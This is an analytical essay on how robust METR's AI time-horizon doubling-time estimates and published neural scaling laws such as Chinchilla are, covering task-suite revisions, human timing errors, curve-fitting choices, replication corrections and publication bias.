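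METR's chart shows no such burst because its method assumes that difficulty rises evenly and fits each curve to a model's results on all the tasks. After a simple rescaling, METR's horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match the new method's time horizons. METR's line may therefore be a better measure of general ability on its task suite than of exactly how long a task models could do. Because both sets of numbers come from the same test results, the match isn't independent evidence that progress was steady.

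For other kinds of work, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a weak link between the two for video-understanding tasks, and another group's study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On such tasks, a longer time horizon would be weak evidence of greater ability.

The relation between task length and difficulty could also change at longer lengths. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human times for such tasks are difficult to measure. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If difficulty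 rises only slowly with length among the new tasks, measured horizons will rise quickly without much gain in ability. If it rises unusually fast, the trend will flatten even though models keep improving at the same rate.

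## How much does the measured doubling time change when the analysis changes?

When METR removed the public tasks from its suite, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%. A large change in one model's horizon can have little effect on the doubling time, because the doubling time comes from the slope of a line through many models.

The usual formula for a fitted line connects them. If D is a model's release date, D̄ is the average date, and a reanalysis raises that one model's horizon by δ doublings, the slope changes by

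δ × (D − D̄) / Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)²

A model in the middle of the period hardly affects the slope, but one at either end affects it more, especially if the period is short. The cut in Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes is 0.74 doublings. If a cut of that size applied only to the newest of eleven models, evenly spaced over three years with a doubling time of 131 days, the doubling time would lengthen to 136 days. With five models evenly spaced over one year and a doubling time of 89 days, the same cut to the newest would lengthen it to 104 days.

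### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15, kept 102 unchanged, and changed the definition or the human time of another 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored.

METR then tested 14 of its 33 models again. The others were no longer available, needed too much adaptation, or had never been near the frontier. Individual horizons changed a lot. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the March 2023 version fell by 35%. GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Most of the new estimates were within the old 95% intervals, though the estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 was just below its old interval.

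The effect on the doubling time depends on which years the line covers.

| Models in the fit | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change in the middle row as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, so the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

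The slope became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. A line through only the November 2023 GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives a doubling time of 159 days with the old estimates and 109 days with the new ones. Those two models exaggerate the effect because they had the largest fall and the largest rise, but the full fit also became steeper.

The starting year affects the doubling time more than the suite does, so a doubling time quoted without its starting year omits the more important choice. Changing the suite shortens the doubling time by about a fifth in the two lower rows. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens it by 44% on the old suite and 55% on the new one. On the new suite, that reduces the doubling time from 196 days to 89, and the time for a tenfold rise in the horizon from about 21 months to less than 10.

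The new estimate of 131 days lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns against reading too much into this. The interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share most of their tasks, their results should have agreed more closely. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The two fits also use different sets of models, which accounts for some of the difference.

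The larger suite did make estimates of individual horizons more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate and is now 2.3 times, which is still a wide margin for a single model.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To isolate the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had clearly different success rates, and both did better under Vivaria. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizons under either system. METR therefore attributes most of the January changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

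### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

METR replaced much more of the measurement in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second suite with much longer tasks. On this suite, the paper reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), which falls between the January suite's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. How closely the two suites' results agree depends on whether the fits cover the same years.

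Even rough agreement between suites is better evidence than another analysis of the old results, because a quirk in the old tasks can't affect results on new ones. But METR designed both suites, and the steady growth was still measured on tasks whose success is easy to verify.

The models did worse on the November tests that also required judgment. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also performed worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

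These results measure ability at one date. They don't show that judgment is improving more slowly than coding, because models could be far behind on tasks that require judgment and still be improving at the same rate. METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models to find out.

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across different kinds of work. According to a later METR note by one of the original study's main authors, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. The same author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

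A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields doubled every 196 days, computer use would stay roughly three to three and a half years behind software. Measurements in the two fields can therefore give the same doubling time but very different estimates of what models can do today.

Sometimes the time-horizon method doesn't transfer to other benchmarks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need, and the METR author says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing. If human effort doesn't predict success, a fitted time horizon and its doubling time have little meaning.

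### Different curves through the same results

Analysts can also keep every test result and change the statistical method. METR's March 2026 note does this in detail. It starts with the error in METR's curve-fitting program, whose correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The program penalized steep success curves, a technique called regularization, so the curves it fitted were slightly too shallow.

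A simple example shows why this distorts the trend. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. If its success curve has a steepness β of 1, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 9 hours. If β is 0.8, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the horizon is 15.6 hours. For a weak model that solves 10% of one-minute tasks, the horizon is 6.7 seconds with the steeper curve and 3.9 seconds with the shallower one. Making both curves shallower therefore raises the strong model's horizon and lowers the weak model's, which makes the trend steeper. METR's actual errors were much smaller because its program fits each model's curve to results at every task length, but they also tended to make the trend steeper.

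The same mechanism affects the estimates for Opus 4.6. Capable models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve becomes shallower to fit those failures, which can raise the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

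METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some gave every model's curve the same steepness, some allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others used running averages with no fixed shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve.

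METR also tested the methods on groups of related tasks that it had left out of the fit, and the curve with a shared steepness predicted the results best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that this curve was more accurate than METR's standard method, on 11 of 12 measures. Their own, more flexible curves did better still, and put some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's 95% intervals. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

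METR has published both the task and the solution for 34 of its 228 tasks. Removing these 34 changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, and some horizons go up. Opus 4.6's horizon changes more because the model scored high on a few machine-learning tasks.

That exception matters for claims of recent acceleration. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. If GPT-5.2's horizon stayed near six hours on the private tasks, Opus 4.6's lead would shrink from 100% to about 20%. A doubling in two months looks like a dramatic speed-up, but a 20% gain is roughly what the old seven-month doubling time would produce over that period.

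METR's note concerns horizons, but the slope formula indicates how its results would affect the trend. Most of the alternatives lower the newest models' 50% horizons more than the older ones', so they would lengthen the doubling time. The effect would be small for a trend measured over six years but could be substantial for one measured over a single year. Even with a correct curve for each model, the shape of the trend through the horizons would remain uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reports that four different growth curves fit METR's data about equally well.

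METR concludes that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical choices. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a handful that suit a model can have a large effect on its measured horizon. METR's confidence intervals already allow for this, and they often extend a factor of two in each direction. However, dropping the shortest tasks, or giving every task equal weight regardless of how many similar ones there are, changes horizons by less than 10%.

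### Three engineers per task

In an essay for Transformer, Nathan Witkin harshly criticizes the human times on the vertical axis of METR's chart. He calculates that METR had only about three successful human attempts for each task in its main collection. METR recruited the engineers who attempted the tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from so few people in one social circle to software engineers as a whole.

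He also objects that METR paid the engineers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Bonuses partly offset that incentive. On top of $50 to $100 an hour, an engineer who succeeded got half the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time on the task, and whoever finished fastest also got the full rate multiplied by that average. Suppose the rate is $75 and the average time is two hours. Someone who succeeds in three hours earns $225 plus a $75 bonus, for a total of $300. Someone who finishes first in one hour earns the same total, from $75 in hourly pay and bonuses of $75 and $150. But an engineer who doesn't expect to be fastest still has some reason to take longer.

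Witkin is right that these times are a poor basis for statements about engineers in general. METR itself estimates that the noise is large. In its March note, it puts 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging three attempts with independent errors would narrow this to a factor of about 1.9. For tasks without usable timings, METR used researchers' estimates, and it puts 80% of those within a factor of four.

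Errors in METR's recorded task times affect the doubling time mainly if they grow or shrink, as a percentage, with task length. If hourly pay made everyone take 50% longer on every task, the doubling time would not change. When all the recorded times are too long by the same factor c, the logarithm of every task's length is too high by ln c. A model's predicted success depends only on the difference between its log horizon and the log task length, so every model's fitted log horizon also rises by ln c. The slope of the trend, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

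Several of METR's conventions multiply its task-length estimates by a roughly constant factor. METR combines the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, and an ordinary mean would give averages about 25% higher. Its engineers were skilled professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster. It also ignores failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

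### Reanalyzing the human times

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis tested these conventions, accounting for failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The code is public, and AI wrote almost all of it.

The uncertainty intervals for horizons became 14% wider. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after three hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

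The effect of failed attempts shows how both findings can be true. A 47% rise is only 0.2 doublings more than a 28% rise. At 196 days per doubling, six years contain about 11 doublings. Even if the smaller correction applied to the oldest models and the larger one to the newest, the total would grow by only 0.2 doublings, and the doubling time would change by less than 2%.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon relative to human performance instead of a fixed success rate. Its horizon estimates are quite sensitive to the strength of the human baseline, but using a stronger baseline moved the projected date of human-level performance only from early 2026 to late 2026.

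ErnestScribbler couldn't test the bias that arises if stronger engineers attempt the longer tasks. That bias wouldn't cancel in this way, because it would lower the newest models' horizons but not those of older models.

Errors in the opposite direction are just as plausible. METR had no usable timings for most of its longest tasks, so it estimated their lengths, and those estimates could be too high. The largest values in any noisy set of measurements also tend to be too high. As a rough check, METR capped every task's length at eight hours in its March note, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and affected older models less.

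Suppose the recorded times of tasks around five hours long, near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, are wrong by a factor of 1.5, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and GPT-2's two-second horizon are correct. The table shows the effect on the doubling time for two lines, each drawn through just two models. The first line runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, and the second from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, 81 months later.

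| Recorded times of tasks near five hours | Opus 4.5's corrected horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling time since GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3.7 months | 6.1 months |
| Too short, because stronger engineers did them | 8 hours | 3.0 months | 5.9 months |
| Too long, because researchers overestimated them | 3 hours 33 minutes | 4.9 months | 6.4 months |

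METR's author argues that errors in task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, even if they depend on length, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. He credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the point that errors in the untimed long tasks could still lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Over nine months, such errors could make the difference between a striking acceleration and a modest one.

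### Biases that every variant shares

The long-run doubling time stays similar across a wide range of changes to the statistics and the human times. This is good evidence that no single technical choice produced the trend. But most of these reanalyses use the same suite and test results, so they aren't independent confirmations, and a bias in that data would affect them all.

Suppose models' horizons double every six months on tasks that a computer can grade and every ten months on ordinary work. If a suite contains only tasks that a computer can grade, one analysis might give a doubling time of 5.6 months and another 6.3. The narrow range would correctly show that the statistical method matters little, but it would not show that both estimates are about four months too short for ordinary work.

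Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time is a meaningful, well-measured quantity, then check how well time predicts difficulty. Both assumptions are open to challenge. Witkin points out that no model in the original study solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the headline result. This is a fair objection to the level of ability the chart shows, but not by itself to the slope, and METR found similar but noisier trends on subsets of its tasks.

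METR's choice of tasks could also affect the slope. The author acknowledges that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could favor the kinds of work where progress is about to be fast. Developers can also train on almost any automatically graded task, so to avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which he says is hard.

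Defenders of the chart often cite the comparison across domains as independent support. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin objects that those benchmarks have many of the same weaknesses. Many of their human times are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. These problems weaken the comparison but don't make it worthless. Guessed times would produce the same slope by accident only if their errors grew with task length, but heavy training could steepen every line at once.

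Fitting a different curve or averaging human times differently can't detect that kind of shared bias. METR's judgment tasks could, if METR keeps them private and gives the same ones to future models. These tasks are harder to train for because people have to grade the answers. A slower rise on them would reveal an error that every analysis of the existing suites would miss.

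## How reliable are published neural scaling laws?

Scaling charts avoid some of the problems of the time-horizon chart. A model's loss doesn't depend on how fast an engineer works, and researchers can train a family of models to study scaling instead of waiting for companies to release them. But researchers still have to decide how to count a model's size, how to tune each training run, which runs to keep and which curve to fit. Different decisions have produced very different exponents, even when every fit looked nearly perfect.

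### The standard formula

The most influential formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a language model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

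E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, using ten times as many parameters reduces A/N^α by 55%.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens for each of them, or 1.4 trillion in total. With the values that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later estimated, the formula gives

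L ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The irreducible part makes up 92% of this, so even an infinitely large model with infinite data could lower the loss by only 8%.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of training compute, which is roughly C = 6ND. More parameters then mean fewer tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best division is where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

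and that the best number of parameters grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If the exponents are equal, a is 0.5, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

### A nearly perfect fit with the wrong exponent

Leaving out E is an easy mistake because the resulting curve can still fit very well. Suppose the true loss is L = 1.7 + 2x^(−0.1), where x is training compute in some unit. An analyst measures the loss without error at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and fits a pure power law, L = kx^(−c), as a straight line on log axes.

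| x | True loss | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 3.29 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| 1 million | 2.20 | 1.96 |
| 1 billion | 1.95 | 1.43 |

The fit has an R² of 0.997, and its errors in the first four rows are at most 0.7%. But its exponent is 0.045, less than half the true value of 0.1. When x exceeds about 23 million, the fit also predicts losses below 1.7, which are impossible.

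The fitted exponent is too low because the slope on log axes is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that can still fall. That share is 54% at x = 1 and 37% at x = 1,000, so the slope falls from 0.054 to 0.037, and a straight-line fit gives an average of these slopes. A scaling law with an irreducible loss should therefore curve on log axes, and a perfectly straight line over a long range would be a reason to suspect the formula.

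This problem has occurred in fits to real models. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six models from the open Pythia family with and without E. Leaving E out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold.

The missing E also helps explain a disagreement between two studies. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as C^(−0.057), but Hoffmann's formula implies an exponent between 0.155 and 0.178 for the part of the loss above E. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used Hoffmann's formula to simulate losses for models as small as Kaplan's, counted model size as Kaplan did, and fitted a power law without E. The fitted exponent was between 0.066 and 0.069, close to Kaplan's even though the data came from Hoffmann's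 formula.

### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways. Two compared training runs fairly directly, and the third fitted the formula above to the results of more than 400 runs. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI wanted to replicate the third but didn't have the data. They recovered most of it from a chart in the paper, where each point's position showed a run's model size and compute, and its color showed the loss. The color scale limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

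Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs. They left five out of the main fit because those runs had very little data for their size and unusually high losses.

| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

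The difference in B looks the most dramatic, but the data barely constrain B. The statistically clear differences are in E and β.

Part of the problem was rounding. The published paper gave β as 0.28, whereas a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. Because D is so large, this difference in its exponent makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The rounding accounted for most of the visible misfit between the published formula and the data.

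The other problem was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, as Hoffmann's team confirmed after the first version of the replication appeared. Such programs adjust the values step by step and stop when further improvement seems negligible. This one stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller.

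Early stopping also explains why the original paper's interval for a was implausibly narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. To estimate the uncertainty, Hoffmann's team refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data. Each refit stopped close to its starting values, so all of them gave nearly the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval, based on 240 runs, was about 50 times as wide. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the original would take 2,500 (50²) times as many runs, or about 600,000, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

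These errors changed the recommended ratio of training data to parameters. At Chinchilla's size, the two sides of the equation for the best split between parameters and data are about 0.029 and 0.041 with Hoffmann's values, so adding data would help more than adding parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that those values imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with 20 and its other two methods also gave about 20. With the corrected values, the two sides are almost equal at 20 tokens per parameter, and the three methods agree.

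The corrected formula is still quite uncertain far beyond the data. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit. Including the five excluded runs also changed the fit, raising β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. But Hoffmann's published values fitted the data significantly worse than the new estimates, with or without those runs.

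### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about model size

Kaplan's team had found that the best number of parameters for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, whereas Hoffmann's team found C^0.50. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would use 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much data, while one following Hoffmann's rule would use ten times as much of each. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so developers used a lot of compute on models that were too large for their data.

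Hoffmann's team suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's approach, then made one correction after another. The table gives their results on one of two datasets.

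| Setup | Exponent a | R² | Best tokens per parameter across the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's approach | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune each model size separately, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

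The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first obtained 0.88, then adjusted it for the effect of batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update.

All three important corrections affect small models most. Kaplan's team didn't count the computation in the output layer, which was about 10% of the total in the largest models and 90% in the smallest. The warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than the smallest models' ideal training runs, so they needed extra data to get past it. The batch size was large and fixed, so the small models would have had only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning rate decay made little difference, and the last setup reached Hoffmann's exponent without any decay.

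The R² never fell below 0.993 while the exponent dropped by 40%. A systematic error that shrinks steadily as models grow tilts the line but leaves it nearly straight, so a high R² is very weak evidence that the exponent is right.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had measured model size without counting the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song estimate that a model has about 47,500 × n^(1/3) of these, where n is the number of its other parameters. A model with 100,000 other parameters then has about 2.2 million embedding parameters, and one with a billion has about 47.5 million. The second model is 10,000 times as large as the first if embeddings are left out, but about 450 times as large if they are counted.

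To check the algebra, Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and fitted the results twice. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The same training runs therefore supported either team's advice, depending on which parameters they counted.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to counting, but in Porian and colleagues' table it accounts for a little under 40% of the fall in the exponent. The estimates differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues set out to explain the unadjusted 0.88. Barkeshli and colleagues later trained models with only two layers and obtained an exponent of 0.74 when they excluded embeddings, and nearly equal growth in parameters and data when they included them. That supports Pearce and Song's view, though the training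 details may matter more for deeper models.

### What the papers leave out

Porian's team could trace the disagreement because it could reconstruct much of what Kaplan's team had done. Many papers don't report enough for that. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a quantified scaling law.

| Detail | Papers without it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
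| Description of the training setup | 11 |
| Definition of the variables in the equation | 15 |
| Description of the evaluation | 22 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 23 |
| Analysis code | 32 |
| Scores or saved models | 34 |

Most papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50, and some had only four. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. More than half reported no meaningful check of their scaling law.

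Li and colleagues then changed one decision at a time and refitted the formula to three sets of data: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs and their own new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every type of decision they examined affected the fitted law, though some choices hardly mattered.

The most worrying result is that the formula's best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on the range of the data. For large budgets, fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. A team that expects a certain ratio and trains only models near it could therefore confirm its expectation whether or not it is correct. Removing the largest models also shifted the estimate considerably.

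The starting values for the fitting program had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data starting from Hoffmann's published coefficients, they got almost exactly the same coefficients, although a search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit. Using an earlier result as the starting point can make a replication look more successful than it is.

Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of finding the best for each, also changed the results dramatically. Kaplan's original equation was hard to use because fitting it kept producing the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single token. Approximating compute as 6ND instead of counting it exactly made no visible difference. How errors were measured mattered less than most other decisions, but still produced a wide range of recommended data budgets.

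Li and colleagues offer a checklist of details to report. They don't prescribe a single procedure, because none is known to guarantee a good fit. The checklist would let other researchers find the cause of a wrong exponent much sooner, though it wouldn't prevent the error.

### Is the formula the right shape?

Even a well-fitted formula may have the wrong shape. Barkeshli and colleagues compared Hoffmann's formula with two flexible methods that don't assume a power law, a small neural network and kernel regression, which estimates each run's loss from the losses of similar runs. They used the reconstructed Chinchilla data without the five outliers. They fitted each method to a random 80% of the runs, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

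The flexible methods had almost half the formula's mean squared error. Because the errors are squared, a typical prediction was only about 30% closer. The formula evidently misses some structure in the data. For example, it assumes that β is the same for every model size, but when the team fitted a separate curve for each size, β mostly ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some of that variation must be noise, because each curve used only a fraction of the runs.

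The comparison tests how well the methods fill gaps, because in a random split most of the hidden runs lie between runs that the method has seen. A scaling law's main use is to predict runs larger than any in the data, and flexible methods can fail badly there. When model size and the amount of training data are both far outside the observed range, this kind of kernel regression drifts back to predicting the average loss in the data, so it would eventually predict that an extremely large model is about as good as an average one from 2022. A fairer test of forecasting would hide the largest runs.

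Replacing the formula with a more flexible neural network didn't change the main advice. The network gave exponents of 0.482 for parameters and 0.504 for data, compared with 0.513 and 0.487 from the formula.

Barkeshli and colleagues also disclose that, in almost every case, they had to trim the range of compute by hand before fitting the final exponents, because the neural network's predictions behaved strangely near the edges of the data. They say that most of their exponents were sensitive to the range used, and that their confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Trimming may well have been sensible, but the intervals don't show how much it changed the exponents.

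### Publication bias

Publication bias occurs when results influence which studies, runs or ranges get published. It could make scaling laws seem more universal and regular than they are, even if every published fit is correct.

Selective reporting could distort published scaling laws in at least three ways. Researchers may train a family of models, find that the loss doesn't follow a clean curve and never publish the result. They may exclude runs that spoil the fit. Or they may fit several ranges of the data and report the one that gives the straightest line or the most attractive exponent. In the earlier example, fitting only the first three points would give an exponent of 0.048 and fitting only the last three would give 0.043, without any false data.

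Data exclusions are well documented, but there is little evidence that they created bias. Li and colleagues list papers that dropped their smallest models, early stages of training or badly performing outliers. These papers disclosed the exclusions and usually had a technical reason for them. Besiroglu and colleagues published their results both with and without the five outliers. There appears to be no direct evidence that researchers have hidden failed fits, though such evidence would be hard to find. Companies might also keep their most useful scaling results secret, which would remove good fits from the published record instead of bad ones.

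Medicine and economics have standard tests for publication bias, but no such test appears to have been published for scaling exponents. The closest is in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which examines how design decisions affect language models' performance. It uses the PET-PEESE method to check whether less precise estimates tend to be larger. After correction, the effects of three architectural features were between about 0.015 and 0.034, and the others were near zero. The paper notes that this method can't correct for models that nobody trained or reported.

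The same method could work on exponents. Suppose the true exponent is 0.35 in every study, but researchers publish only estimates above it. Small studies with a standard error of 0.10 would then report 0.43 on average, and large ones with a standard error of 0.02 would report 0.366. Extending a line through these two averages to a standard error of zero gives the true exponent, 0.35, and reveals the bias.

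In practice, three things would make the test hard to interpret.

- It needs trustworthy standard errors. If an analyst weighted studies by their precision, as is usual, an interval 50 times too narrow would give a study 2,500 times too much weight.
- Small studies usually train small models. Leaving out embeddings raises the exponent a most in small models, so small studies could report higher values even if every study were published.
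- Exponents really do vary. Barkeshli and colleagues found that α was about 1 for text from a very simple language model and about 0.5 for ordinary text, with the same kind of training.

An analyst would therefore have to compare studies with similar data, model sizes and counting rules, and recalculate the standard errors from the original runs. Only 17 of the 51 papers in Li's survey provide scores or saved models, so there may not be enough comparable studies yet.

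PET-PEESE would also miss a preference for clean fits, because selecting for a high R² needn't push the exponent in either direction. Another approach is to compare papers from journals and conferences with unreviewed preprints. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for making AI systems more efficient, makes this comparison using the share of papers that report an improvement, adjusting for scale and year. A similar study could compare how often each group reports a clean scaling law. But if researchers abandon failed fits before writing anything, neither group will include them. The best solution is for researchers to announce the models, the range and the fitting method before training begins, and publish the result whatever it is.

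### Why the basic pattern is still credible

The corrections changed the coefficients and the advice much more than they changed the predicted losses. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, Hoffmann's unrounded values give a loss of 1.92 and Besiroglu's give 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. If parameters and data both grew tenfold, Hoffmann's values predict a further fall of 0.115 and Besiroglu's predict 0.088. These predicted improvements differ by about 30%, but both fits predict that the loss would continue to fall.

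The best division of compute between model size and training data is hard to estimate, partly because the loss hardly changes near it. With Besiroglu's values and Chinchilla's compute, training on 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would raise the loss by only 0.004. That increase would be almost invisible on a chart, but it is equivalent to wasting about 15% of the compute, which is expensive for a developer. Two studies can therefore arrive at very different estimates of the best model size and still predict nearly the same loss.

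Later work also supports Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.5. Besiroglu's refit, Barkeshli's neural network and Porian's new models all gave values between 0.48 and 0.52. The first two reuse the same earlier runs, but Porian's models were trained independently, on different data and with a different design.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed from a standard calculation based on the models' dimensions by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Correcting the counts left the fitted values and the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter essentially unchanged. They also tested the result by deliberately distorting its inputs.

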